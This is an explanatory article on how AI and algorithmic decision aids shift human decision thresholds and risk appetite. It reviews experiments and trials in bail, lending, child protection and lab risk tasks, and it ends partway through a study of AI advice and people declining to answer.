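# AI decision aids and human risk appetite in high-stakes choices

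## Decision aids, risk and the threshold for acting

A decision aid is a system that gives a person a prediction, warning or recommendation but leaves the final decision to them. Doctors, loan officers, pilots, judges and military staff all use such systems. Some are as simple as a points table. Those built on machine learning or a language model are AI advisers. An aid can change a decision by changing what the person believes about a danger. It may also change how much danger the person will accept. These effects are easy to confuse because either can lead to the same biopsy, rejected loan or air strike.

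In a hospital, software may estimate a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test, or propose a particular antibiotic based on symptoms and earlier treatment. Both examples come from the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which describes such software as informing a clinician's decision but "not intended to replace or direct" the clinician's judgement.

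A bank looks at a credit score, which the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *What is a credit score?* defines as "a prediction of your credit behavior". The bank may go further and advise its staff to turn down applicants above a certain level of risk. An employee still often makes the final decision, as McKay (2025) notes in *Who decides?*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis.

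The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1332/2011* (2011) defines two kinds of message from the collision avoidance system on airliners. A traffic advisory warns the crew that a nearby aircraft is a potential threat, and a resolution advisory recommends a manoeuvre to keep the aircraft apart.

Military staffs use software that combines satellite images, sensor data and phone signals into analyses, predictions and recommendations. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, some armed forces compute the civilian casualties they expect from an attack, and commanders use the figure as one input in judging whether the attack would be proportionate. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System, which merges intelligence for commanders and speeds up targeting, had about 50,000 users in January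 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026).

People who make "the final decision" have more freedom in some settings than in others. According to the aviation safety publication *ACAS II Bulletin*, international rules forbid pilots to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone but require them to follow a resolution advisory promptly. After a resolution advisory, pilots still fly the aircraft but have almost no choice. The FDA has a similar concern about medicine. It keeps software for critical, time-sensitive decisions under its medical device rules because it considers clinicians unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice.

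### Predictions and recommendations

A prediction is the aid's estimate of how likely an outcome is, such as "20% risk of default". A recommendation is the aid's statement of what to do, such as "reject the loan". People often use the two words interchangeably. The FDA, for instance, lists a cardiovascular risk estimate among its examples of software that makes recommendations. The difference matters for risk appetite because a recommendation, unlike a prediction, includes a judgment about how much risk is too much.

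Suppose two lenders buy the same software, and it gives an applicant a 20% chance of default. One lender rejects anyone above 10% and the other rejects anyone above 25%, so the same prediction produces a recommendation to reject at the first lender and to approve at the second. McKay describes a recommendation as a "normative mapping from prediction to action", normative because someone has to decide where to set the threshold. At the lenders, a credit committee probably set it, while in a courtroom it may be the legislature that does so, and in a hospital a panel of specialists.

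Warnings fall between predictions and recommendations. A traffic advisory works as a prediction because it proposes no action, but the system issues it only when another aircraft comes within a distance that an engineer chose.

The economist Alex Albright, whose work McKay presents, sorts decision systems by how much they rely on algorithms. In the first kind, people decide without any algorithmic information. In the second, they see a prediction, and in the third, they see a prediction and a recommendation. In the fourth, a rule based on the algorithm dictates the outcome. The second and third kinds are decision aids. Organisations often introduce predictions and recommendations on the same day, which makes it hard to tell afterwards which one changed people's behaviour.

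### The decision threshold

Perceived risk is the probability the decision maker assigns to the bad outcome after seeing all the available information, including the aid's prediction. It can differ from that prediction. For example, a doctor who has just examined a patient may believe the risk is 15% even though the aid predicts 8%.

Risk appetite is how much perceived risk a person accepts before acting to avoid it. It can be measured as a decision threshold, the level of perceived risk at which the person starts to act. In medicine, this threshold can be low or high. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* explains that doctors may treat for malaria even when it is not very probable, because it kills quickly, but want near certainty before they start chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion.

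A short calculation shows where the threshold comes from. Let p be the perceived risk. A person who does not act when the harm was coming makes a miss. A person who acts when no harm was coming raises a false alarm. Correct decisions serve as the baseline and cost nothing. Then

- not acting has an expected cost of p × (cost of a miss);
- acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm).

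Acting is the better choice when

p × (cost of a miss) > (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm).

Collecting the terms in p on one side gives the threshold, written p*:

p* = (cost of a false alarm) / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

If a false alarm carries a loss of 1 and a miss a loss of 9, the threshold for acting is p* = 1 / (1 + 9) = 10%. At a perceived risk of 5%, the average loss is 0.45 from not acting and 0.95 from acting, so it is better to wait. At 20%, the average loss is 1.8 from not acting and 0.8 from acting, so it is better to act. At exactly 10%, both are 0.9. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two losses, so losses of 1,000 and 9,000 would give the same threshold.

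*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) uses the example of a urologist deciding whether to biopsy a man who may have aggressive prostate cancer. A urologist who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one such cancer has a threshold of 10%, and so treats a missed cancer as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy. Researchers can also start from a person's threshold and work out how that person weighs the two errors. This is useful because people can seldom say how much worse one error is than another, but they can say at what risk they would act. In an example from *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a man who would accept a biopsy at a 20% risk but refuse it at any lower risk considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

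Official guidelines imply ratios too. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) cites an American guideline that doctors should consider preventive drugs for women whose five-year risk of invasive breast cancer exceeds 1.66%. If treating and not treating are equally good choices at exactly that risk, withholding the drug from a woman who will develop cancer is about 59 times as bad as giving it to one who will not.

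Several fields use this formula. Dominitz and Manski credit the physicians Pauker and Kassirer with first deriving it, in 1975, and note that Elkan reached the same result in machine learning in 2001, under the name of cost-sensitive learning. They find the same structure in bail, police searches, credit and fraud detection. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write the formula as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. With B at 9 and H at 1, the threshold is again 10%.

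The harm done by a miss is only the harm that acting would have prevented, so it depends on how well the action works. Vickers and colleagues imagine a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and causes a stroke or serious bleeding in 1% of those who take it. If the two harms are equally bad, the drug is worth giving above a 10% risk, because a tenth of 10% is 1%. If the drug cuts the risk by a fifth, the threshold drops to 5%, even though nobody has become more cautious. Comparing thresholds therefore reveals something about risk appetite only when the available actions and their effects stay the same.

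The formula also has limits. A person can often gather more information before deciding. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds for a doctor who can order a diagnostic test. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, test between the two, and treat at once above the higher one. Djulbegovic and colleagues add that the classic formula counts the same harm twice when the treatment is meant to prevent the event that defines the disease, as with a recurring blood clot. They also note that doctors' real thresholds often differ from those the formula yields. This gap is a problem for using the formula as advice, but it matters less for measuring appetite, where the aim is to find the threshold people actually apply.

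Thresholds differ between people for good reasons, so a threshold that differs from the aid's is not a sign of error. A father of school-age children may want any lethal cancer found early and accept a biopsy at a low risk of cancer, while an older man who dislikes invasive procedures may accept one only at a higher risk. In one version of the formula by Djulbegovic and colleagues, doubling the weight a patient gives to the harms of treatment doubles the threshold.

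### Two ways a decision can change

Without a decision aid, a urologist whose threshold for ordering a biopsy is 10% would not order one for a patient whose risk they put at 8%. If the urologist does order the biopsy after using an aid, there are two simple explanations.

Perhaps the urologist's probability estimate, p, changed. The aid's prediction was 14%, and the urologist found it credible and now believes 12%, which is above the 10% threshold. The urologist's view of what risk is acceptable has not changed.

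Alternatively, the threshold p* moved. The urologist still puts the probability of cancer at 8%, but the aid flagged the patient for biopsy, and missing a cancer after a flag would be worse than missing one without a flag. If a miss now counts 19 times as much as a needless biopsy, up from 9 times, the threshold falls from 10% to 1 / (1 + 19) = 5%, and 8% is enough to justify a biopsy.

Only a change in the threshold p* is a shift in risk appetite. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) make the same distinction in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, writing that advice can act by "shifting beliefs" and by "altering preferences". The biopsy order doesn't show whether the advice changed beliefs, preferences or both, so an experiment has to measure or fix one of them before it can treat a changed decision as evidence about the other.

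Following an aid's recommendations is different from changing one's appetite for risk. A loan officer who agrees with the software in 95 cases out of 100 may find its predictions convincing, may have a threshold close to the one built into it, or may have stopped thinking about the cases. The ICRC fears the last of these in war, where a person who launches an attack solely on a system's output becomes "a human rubber stamp". Such a person's decisions follow the system's threshold, but their own view of acceptable risk may not have changed and might resurface when the system is switched off. Heavy reliance can therefore be mistaken for a change in risk appetite. A person can also become bolder or more cautious while ignoring most of what the aid recommends.

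Accuracy is also distinct from risk appetite. An accurate aid makes predictions that match what happens, but its accuracy doesn't determine how much risk is too much. A faulty aid can change people's decisions without changing their appetite for risk. Vickers and colleagues imagine a cancer model whose predictions have been divided by ten. It still ranks patients in the right order, so it scores as well as before on a common measure of accuracy. But a man with a 40% risk is told 4% and declines a biopsy he would otherwise have wanted. His choice appears reckless only because he was misinformed about his risk.

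Dominitz and Manski show that, with a correct model and enough data, a researcher can supply the probabilities without knowing what the decision maker values, and the decision maker can choose the threshold afterwards, at no loss. If the model is flawed, it can be better to choose the prediction method and the threshold together. Real models are usually flawed to some degree, so a threshold that looks odd in theory may be a sensible correction by a user who has learned to distrust the model.

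### Bolder or more cautious about what?

Being bolder means accepting more perceived risk of a specific harm, and being more cautious means accepting less. These terms have no fixed meaning unless the harm is specified, because every threshold for acting trades one harm against another.

In bail decisions, a judge who detains a suspect is cautious about a new crime or a missed court date but takes a greater risk of jailing someone harmless. McKay points out that a person can lose a job after even a few days in jail, and that people in jail are more likely to plead guilty. One defendant in Kentucky, arrested in 2018 on drug, gun and traffic charges, could not pay bail of $7,500 and spent 83 days in jail before trial. A judge who lowers the threshold for detention accepts more detentions like this one, including those of people who would have stayed out of trouble.

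| Setting | Acting means | A miss | A false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | ordering a biopsy | an undetected cancer | a needless invasive procedure |
| Bank | rejecting a loan | a loan that goes bad | turning away someone who would have repaid |
| Cockpit | an avoiding manoeuvre | a collision | a needless departure from the assigned path |
| Court | detaining a suspect | a new crime or a missed court date | jailing someone harmless |
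| Command post | striking a suspected target | a hostile force left free to attack | an attack on civilians |

In every row, a lower threshold means more caution about a miss and more willingness to risk a false alarm. An officer who strikes on thin evidence may rightly feel careful, having protected the unit, and rightly look reckless to the people living near the target.

The two errors also differ in how easy they are to see. McKay notes that in lending and bail, mistakes are discovered only after lenient decisions, when the borrower defaults or the defendant disappears. Nobody learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. This difference may make people harsher even before they use an aid, so the threshold that the aid changes is not necessarily a good one.

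### What an aid might do to risk appetite

According to what Albright calls the conventional wisdom, algorithms affect decisions because they provide predictions. On that view, an aid changes p but not p*, so risk appetite stays the same. A recommendation that adds no information to the prediction should then have no effect.

Others expect aids to make people more willing to risk the harm the aid guards against. A pilot who trusts a collision warning might accept closer traffic, and an investor with a risk model might hold riskier assets. The threshold for acting to avoid that harm would then rise, even when the aid gives no advice.

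Equally plausible reasons suggest that decision aids could make people more cautious. An aid reminds people of rare harms and records the warnings they ignore. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that a doctor may order a test for fear of going against the algorithm's advice and missing a diagnosis. The threshold for testing would then fall, and doctors would order more needless tests.

Finally, an aid may move people toward whatever it recommends, rather than consistently toward more or less risk. McLaughlin and Spiess's model of bail works this way if the judge suffers an extra loss for any error made against the recommendation. Suppose the extra loss is 10, and the basic losses are again 1 for jailing someone harmless and 9 for releasing someone who reoffends. When the aid recommends jail, the loss from releasing someone who reoffends rises to 19, and the threshold for detention falls from 10%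 to 1/20, or 5%. When the aid recommends release, the loss from jailing someone harmless rises to 11, and the threshold rises to 11/20, or 55%. A judge who perceives a 30% risk would therefore detain in the first case and release in the second. A study that compared only average decisions with and without the aid could miss both shifts, because they go in opposite directions.

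## Telling a change in risk appetite from a change in perceived risk

Researchers usually test a decision aid by showing it to some people, withholding it from others and comparing the two groups' decisions. If people are assigned at random, this is a fair test of whether the aid changes decisions, but it doesn't show why. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) describes an example in which 83 law students handed down simulated sentences. When the students saw a risk score, they gave a high-risk defendant a longer sentence and a low-risk defendant a shorter one. The score may have changed either how much risk they perceived or how much they were willing to accept.

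To separate these explanations, a researcher has to measure perceived risk too, and compare decisions made at the same perceived risk. Suppose people with an aid and people without one each consider some applicants 30% likely to default, and those with the aid reject a larger share of them. Both groups perceive the same risk, so something else must explain the gap.

Perceived risk is hard to measure because writing down an estimate, such as a 30% risk of default, makes a person think about default, which may make them stricter. If everyone had to write down an estimate, the group without the aid would start to behave like the group with it, and a real effect of the aid could disappear.

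### Green and Chen's experiment

Green and Chen avoided this problem by asking some participants for probabilities and others for decisions. They treat a decision as having two stages. A person first estimates the risk (the risk-prediction process), then weighs that estimate against other aims, such as a defendant's liberty (the decision-making process). The estimate is p in the threshold formula, and p* comes from the weighing. They expected a score to change the weighing too, because it draws attention to one danger, which is a form of framing.

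In one setting, participants decided whether to detain or release defendants before trial. In the other, they approved or rejected government home-improvement loans meant to help people on low incomes. Green and Chen trained an aid for each setting on records of 47,141 released defendants and 45,218 past loans. The aids were about as accurate as comparable scores in research and practice. Each displayed a risk in steps of ten percentage points and did not recommend a decision, so any change in how participants weighed risk came from the prediction alone.

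The analysis covers 2,140 people in the United States who did the task on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and passed comprehension and attention checks. The study randomly assigned each participant to a setting, to see the aid or not, and to make predictions or decisions. About a quarter estimated the risk for 40 profiles on a scale from 0% to 100%, and the rest made yes-or-no decisions about 30. Both groups saw profiles from the same pool of 300 in each setting. Participants making predictions could earn up to a dollar extra for accuracy, under a scoring rule that rewards honest estimates.

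The average prediction about a person then served as an estimate of the risk the decider perceived. For decisions made with the aid, the average included only predictions by participants who also saw the aid, and for decisions made without it, only predictions by participants who had not seen it. Each average used about 18 predictions.

Green and Chen fitted the following model, leaving aside terms that allow for differences between participants, between profiles and over the course of the session:

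log-odds of detention or rejection = a + b·r + c·s + d·r·s

Here r is perceived risk in units of ten percentage points, and s is 1 if the participant saw the aid and 0 if not. If the aid works only through beliefs, c and d are both zero, because r already reflects the change in belief. A positive c means participants who saw the aid are harsher at any given perceived risk, and a positive d means each extra ten points of perceived risk affects their decisions more.

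### What changed at equal perceived risk

The loan results show that comparing decisions alone can be misleading. Participants without the aid rejected 22.1% of applicants and those with it rejected 23.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. But the aid cut the average perceived risk of default from 38.5% to 24.3%, a fall that should have led to many more approvals.

In the bail setting, perceived risk fell slightly, from 40.6% to 38.9%, and the detention rate fell from 44.5% to 42.1%.

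| Perceived risk | Detained, no aid | Detained, with aid | Loan rejected, no aid | Loan rejected, with aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.6% | 4.7% | 2.8% | 6.0% |
| 30% | 28.1% | 21.8% | 8.7% | 18.8% |
| 50% | 56.4% | 61.1% | 23.9% | 45.8% |
| 70% | 81.0% | 89.8% | 50.8% | 75.3% |

With the aid, participants were more cautious about default at every level of perceived risk, and the odds of rejection roughly doubled. The group's threshold can be roughly measured as the perceived risk at which an applicant had an even chance of rejection. On the fitted curves, it fell from about 69% to about 53%. Few applicants had a perceived risk that high, so the doubling at lower levels is better supported.

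In the bail decisions, by contrast, the even-chance point barely moved, from about 46% to about 45%, but the curve became steeper. Participants with the aid were more willing to release defendants they considered fairly safe and less willing to release those they considered dangerous. Perceived risk had more influence on the decision, and everything else had less. Green and Chen call this greater sensitivity to risk. Participants used risk differently, but they did not become more cautious or bolder overall.

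Green and Chen then simulated decisions about more than 4,000 further people in each setting to estimate the effects of these changes. If the decision aid had altered only beliefs, participants would have rejected 14.9% of loan applications. With the change in how they weighed risk included, they rejected 23.2%. Green and Chen report this 8.3-percentage-point difference as an "8.3%" reduction in government aid. The simulated rate without the decision aid was 22.2%, so the overall loss to applicants was one point. The 8.3-point figure is larger because it also counts the approvals that better predictions alone would have added.

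In the bail simulation, the change in how participants weighed risk reduced detention by 4.9 percentage points for white defendants and 3.0 points for Black defendants. The racial gap in detention rates therefore grew from 5.6 to 7.5 points, which is the 1.9% increase in racial disparity that Green and Chen report. Detention fell more for white defendants probably because participants saw them as lower risks on average.

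The participants did not seem to notice any of this. Green and Chen asked them to divide 100 points among the aims that a judge or loan officer should pursue. Those who had seen the loan aid gave 39 points to the likelihood of repayment and the others gave it 41, a difference that chance could easily explain. An official may therefore sincerely report unchanged priorities while applying a different threshold.

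### Objections to the inference

The inference depends on the people who made predictions and the people who made decisions having the same beliefs. Only the predictors earned money for accuracy, so the deciders may have paid less attention to the loan aid. If so, their perceived risk fell by less than the model assumes, and they would look more cautious than they were. Green and Chen accept that the aid may have had a weaker effect on deciders. They reply that almost half of the applicants whose perceived risk fell were rejected more often with the aid, and that the aid is unlikely to have pushed the two groups' beliefs in opposite directions.

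This reply is weaker than it looks, because chance alone would have raised the rejection rate for about half the applicants if deciders had ignored the aid. A more convincing result is that applicants whose perceived risk fell further were also rejected less often, by about 0.4 points for each extra point of fall, so the deciders were using the aid. At that rate, the average fall of 14 points should have cut the rejection rate by about six points, but it rose by one.

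A different explanation fits the loan data just as well. Participants without the aid put the average risk of default at 38.5%, although only 15.3% of the loans in the sample had defaulted, so they evidently had little idea how common default is. Some participants may not have thought in percentages at all and just turned down the applicants who looked worst compared with the others. The aid would then change which applicants looked worst but leave the share of rejections about the same. The model would record this as a lower threshold, even though nobody had become more worried about default. The experiment cannot rule this out, which is a reason for caution about the loan result in particular.

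Another possible explanation for the steeper bail curve is greater confidence, since people who trust their estimates more may act on them more. Green and Chen answer that confidence cannot explain why participants with the aid rejected more of even the safest loan applicants, and that participants reported no more confidence with the aid than without it. The bail curve could also have become steeper for a statistical reason. People who all see the same score probably hold more similar beliefs than people who guess without one. The average prediction is then closer to each person's own belief, so it predicts their decisions better even if nobody weighs risk differently.

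The aid might instead have led participants to value the benefits of a loan less. Green and Chen consider this unlikely and add that the effect on policy would be much the same. It is also the same kind of change in the threshold formula. If lending brings a smaller benefit, less is lost when an applicant is wrongly rejected, which lowers the threshold.

Green and Chen say the study's main limitation is that it used lay people in a simulation rather than judges and loan officers making real decisions. In defence of this design, they cite research in which judges showed many of the same biases as lay people, and financial professionals reacted even more strongly than lay people to the prospect of losses. They add that lay participants in their earlier experiments responded to risk scores with racial biases similar to those of real judges. These parallels make it plausible that professionals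 would show the same effect, but the study did not measure it in them. Professionals also have training, colleagues and a reputation to protect, any of which could weaken or strengthen the effect.

Green and Chen had run a smaller version of the bail experiment in December 2019 and repeated it in May 2020, with about 240 people each time. Detention rates for the 100 defendants were almost identical in the two rounds. This makes a fluke less likely, but the same team used the same method each time, and only for bail. The studies of working officials described below did not collect probability estimates, so their results can be consistent or inconsistent with Green and Chen's pattern but cannot confirm that risk appetite changed.

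### A randomised trial in a bail court

Research on real courts has mostly found small effects. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed studies of risk scores in criminal justice and concluded that they have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial release and sentencing decisions. Judges often override the scores.

The cleanest evidence comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, where Imai, Jiang and colleagues ran what *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes as the first randomised trial of a modern risk score's effect on judges' decisions. The score, the Public Safety Assessment, uses a defendant's age and criminal record to rate the risks of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a violent one. A formula then turns the ratings into a recommendation. Court staff gave the judge the assessment only if the case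 number ended in an even digit.

The judge could release a defendant on a signature or demand cash bail. The first year's data covered about 1,890 cases, split almost equally between those with the assessment and those without it. The judge chose release on a signature 705 times in each group. Imai and colleagues concluded that the assessment had little overall effect. They also saw hints that it made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores, but only about 400 of the defendants were women.

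Risk appetite can change even when the effect on the total is zero. In Green and Chen's loan setting, the total also hardly moved, but beliefs changed a lot, and so did decisions at equal perceived risk. Shifts in opposite directions can also cancel out, as they did in Dane County.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a slightly updated version of the data and reported the number of decisions for each recommendation. Overall, the judge imposed cash bail in 25.2% of cases without the assessment and 25.6% with it. But where the formula recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it in 43% of cases without seeing the recommendation and 52% after seeing it. Where it recommended release on a signature, the figures for cash bail were 15% and 11%. Agreement with the recommendations was 5.6 percentage points higher when the judge saw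 them, more than chance would easily explain.

This resembles the steeper bail curve in Green and Chen's experiment, and McLaughlin and Spiess's model predicts it for a judge who dreads being wrong after going against the recommendation. But a judge who believed the scores and kept the same threshold would behave the same way. The trial cannot distinguish these explanations because nobody recorded how risky the judge thought each defendant was. The judge also received the scores and the recommendation together, so their effects cannot be separated.

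Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the assessment did not change how often the judge misclassified defendants. This is weak evidence that the judge learned nothing useful from it, although the judge could still have believed a poor prediction. Grimon and Mills note in their study of child protection that the Ben-Michael study had only one judge, so another judge might respond differently.

### Risk scores in child protection

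When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect, a team of US child-protection workers often has only minutes to decide whether to send an investigator. Missing a real case leaves a child in danger, while a false alarm puts a family through a needless and intrusive investigation. Several counties give their teams a score from 1 to 20, based on official records, that estimates how likely the child is to be taken into foster care within two years.

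In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomly gave teams access to such a score in a trial covering 4,681 reports. Workers consulted it in at least 73% of the decisions where they could. Teams with access did not investigate more families overall, or more of the children with high scores. But hospital admissions for injury fell by 21% among children in their group, and investigations shifted towards children who were more likely to come to harm.

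The simplest explanation is that the workers judged the cases better and kept the same threshold. Notes from their meetings suggest the score drew their attention to other useful information, such as recent changes in a family. Grimon and Mills also think the workers considered both the risk and how much good an investigation would do. An action that prevents less harm should have a higher threshold, as with the heart drug in the earlier example.

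However, the steady number of investigations is poor evidence about risk appetite. The agency doesn't have enough staff to visit every family. If staffing largely determines how many families a team can investigate, a team that becomes more worried about missing an abused child can't open many more cases and can only choose different ones.

Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a similar score in a large county in the western United States. Because of a software limitation, teams could see the score in morning sessions but not in afternoon ones. The study used about 130,000 observations, each covering one child in one report. According to its abstract, access to the score had a modest effect. Teams with access investigated fewer low-risk reports and sent more cases to a less formal type of assessment. Their treatment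 of high-risk reports did not change, and the effects faded over time.

The evidence for this is weaker than the main regression's 6,845 observations suggest. The regression compares cases in which the team used the score with cases in which it did not, but teams could choose whether to look at the score and may have looked more often in difficult cases. The abstract describes a before-and-after comparison of morning and afternoon sessions, but Haim and Vaithianathan write in their discussion of limitations that unreliable time records made such a comparison impossible.

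After the county introduced the score, morning teams investigated 48% of reports and afternoon teams 37%, although the average score was the same in both sessions. Without good records from before the score was introduced, nobody can tell how much of this gap already existed. The finding on high-risk reports is also uncertain. In an appendix, the fullest model of the score's availability estimates that teams investigated high-risk reports about five percentage points more often when they could see the score.

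Even if the main result is right, it could occur without a change in risk appetite. A low score reassures the team, so they perceive less risk and investigate fewer cases at the same threshold. The fading effect is just as ambiguous. Teams consulted the score more often over time, so the effect did not fade because they stopped looking at it. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that workers may have learned from the score or learned to disregard it, and that the predictions may have become less accurate.

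One of their tests comes closer to holding risk constant. The screen showed a coloured category next to the score, and the colour changed at fixed cutoffs in the underlying probability. Reports just below and just above a cutoff carry almost the same predicted risk. Teams investigated more often just above the cutoff between orange (high) and red (very high) than just below it. At most of the other cutoffs the colour made no difference, and at the lowest one investigations unexpectedly fell. The increase at red could mean that the colour lowered the teams' threshold for investigating, or equally that it made the child seem to be in more danger, so this test too needs a measure of perceived risk.

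Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, transcribed meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where workers discussed 207 reports. Some teams could see a risk score, and they were told to discuss the report and reach a view before looking at the score. This order makes it possible to see whether the score changed their minds.

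The score very rarely changed the workers' minds. When it matched their judgment, they said so and moved on. When it didn't, they usually attributed the difference to information the score left out, such as the details of the new allegation. They found scores in the middle of the scale useless. The screen also showed the percentage of children at each score who later went into foster care. A team could have used that figure to set a threshold, but Eiermann and colleagues never heard one do so.

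The score reversed a decision in only two cases, both times in favour of investigating. In one, the team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse. After seeing a score of 16, a worker brought up the child's cuts again, which might have been scratches, and argued that the team could not rule out abuse. In the other, which involved alleged sexual abuse, a score of 20 led a worker to say "I don't feel comfortable" about leaving the family alone.

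Both remarks could come from people who had become less willing to risk missing abuse, or from people who now thought abuse more likely, and no one in the room estimated how likely it was. Eiermann and colleagues link the two cases to a larger randomised trial in the same county. Workers with access to the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports and screened out low-risk ones no less often, possibly because they feared missing a child in danger. Grimon and Mills found no such increase for high scores.

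## Encouragement, confidence and the willingness to act

In a courtroom or a child-protection office, a decision aid almost always gives people information about the case, so their beliefs and their risk appetite may change together. In a laboratory, researchers can remove most of that information. If people then take more or less risk, better knowledge is unlikely to be the reason.

### Recommendations made at random

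The cleanest test used advice that openly contained no information. In *Beyond social influence*, Arroyos-Calvera, Lohse and McDonald (2024) gave about 1,280 people in the United Kingdom a series of choices, some of them between two lotteries. In one pair, the safer lottery paid 50 or 60 with equal probability and the riskier one paid 10 or 70, so the safer lottery also paid more on average (55 against 40). Some participants saw a computer's recommendation and were told that the computer was "equally likely to recommend either option". Others saw a recommendation based on earlier participants' choices.

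Without a recommendation, 91% of participants chose the safer lottery. Recommending the riskier one cut that share by 6 to 11 percentage points, and a random recommendation worked about as well as one based on other people's choices. Recommending the safer lottery added only 1 to 4 points, partly because nearly everyone already chose it.

The participants knew the odds, so a random recommendation gave them no reason to perceive less risk. A few nevertheless accepted a greater risk of a low payout, even though the average payout was also lower. This is good evidence that a recommendation can change choices without changing beliefs about risk, but the effect was small and could have causes other than a new attitude to risk. People who barely care which lottery they take may use the recommendation as a tie-breaker, and others may feel they ought to follow it, or feel less responsible if they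 do.

### The balloon task

Encouragement is another kind of message that contains little information. Psychologists often measure risk-taking with the balloon task, in which a player presses a key to inflate a balloon on a screen. Each pump adds a penny to a temporary bank, which the player can cash in at any time but loses if the balloon bursts.

*The Robot Made Me Do It* (Hanoch, Arvizzigno and colleagues, 2021) used a version of the balloon task in which the chance of a burst was 1 in 128 on the first pump, 1 in 127 on the second, and so on. A player who plans to stop after k pumps keeps the money with probability (128 − k)/128, so the average winnings per balloon are k × (128 − k)/128 pence. They peak at 32 pence for a player who plans 64 pumps, and who therefore loses half the balloons on average.

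The experiment had 179 psychology students, most of them women, inflate 30 balloons each. A third played alone, and another third played next to a humanoid robot that gave the instructions and then stayed silent. For the rest, the robot made remarks such as "Why did you stop pumping?" when they stopped before 50 pumps or burst a balloon.

The median student with the encouraging robot pumped 1.23 times as much as the median student playing alone and burst 1.38 times as many balloons. The silent robot made almost no difference. Encouraged students also earned about 1.2 times as much, which suggests that the others stopped too early to maximize their earnings in this game.

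Whether the students' risk appetite changed is less clear. Hanoch and colleagues did not ask them how likely they thought a burst was. A student unsure of the odds could reasonably take "Why did you stop pumping?" as a hint that the balloon would have held. The robot also stayed silent when a student cashed in after 50 pumps, which might have suggested a target.

Hanoch and colleagues propose that encouragement kept students from becoming more cautious after a bad experience. Students playing alone pumped about a fifth less on the balloon after a burst than on the balloon before the burst, while students encouraged by a robot did not cut back. But students with a silent robot did not clearly cut back either, so encouragement can't be the whole explanation.

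A similar experiment with adolescents had a different result. In *Virtual agents and risk-taking behavior in adolescence* (Di Dio, Manzi and colleagues, 2023), 113 participants, mostly about 17 years old, played the balloon task alone and then with a human or robot character on the screen. When the character urged them on, they averaged 1,202 pumps in total, against 1,204 alone. When it told them to be careful, their average fell from 1,158 pumps to 1,042, and their winnings fell by a quarter. Di Dio and colleagues suggest that the solo game may already have led the adolescents to test how far they could go, so encouragement had little to add.

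### The bomb task with a chatbot

In the bomb task, a player decides how many of 64 face-down cards to turn over. Each card pays 20 cents, but one card wipes out all the winnings. Turning over k cards carries a k/64 chance of losing everything, and average winnings are highest at 32 cards.

In the master's thesis *AI and Decision-Making Under Risk*, Bagnari de Seabra (2024) analysed two rounds of this game played by 138 people, about half of whom could consult a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the first round, people without the chatbot chose 26 cards on average and those with it chose 28. In the second, the average fell to 23 for people without the chatbot and stayed at 28 for those with it.

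The outcome of the first round explains much of the gap. People without the chatbot who lost that round chose fewer cards in the second than everyone else, even after allowing for how many they had chosen before. They were reacting to the experience of losing rather than to the odds, since one loss has no bearing on where the computer hides the next losing card. People with the chatbot did not pull back after a loss, but they did not become bolder than before either.

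However, this chatbot did supply useful information. Its instructions were to ask about the participant's attitude to risk and then give advice based on expected utility, which weighs each outcome by its probability. In the second round, 25% of the people with the chatbot chose exactly 32 cards, compared with 5% of those without it. Many of the chatbot users had probably merely learned that 32 pays best on average.

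The evidence has other weaknesses. Only 145 of the 301 people who started the survey finished it. The chatbot version took 16 minutes on average and the other version took 6, so different kinds of people may have dropped out of each. Bagnari de Seabra then excluded seven people for choosing more than 52 cards. Judging by the reported group sizes, six of the seven had no chatbot. Removing bold players mostly from that group makes it look more cautious than the chatbot group, which is the difference the thesis reports.

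### Saying "I don't know"

Before choosing how much risk to take, a person has to decide whether to act at all. A person's willingness to answer a question is the highest perceived risk of being wrong that they will accept before saying "I don't know". Above this decision threshold, they decline to answer, which protects against the harm of a wrong answer.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, measured how often people declined to answer questions in five experiments with 3,132 participants. Everyone got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could decline any of them. Marcoccia and colleagues picked details that online text seldom mentions so that the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always be wrong.

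In the first experiment, participants without the AI declined 36% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6%. The live model sometimes failed to respond, so the team repeated the experiment with recorded wrong answers. In the repeat, the figures were 44% and 3%.

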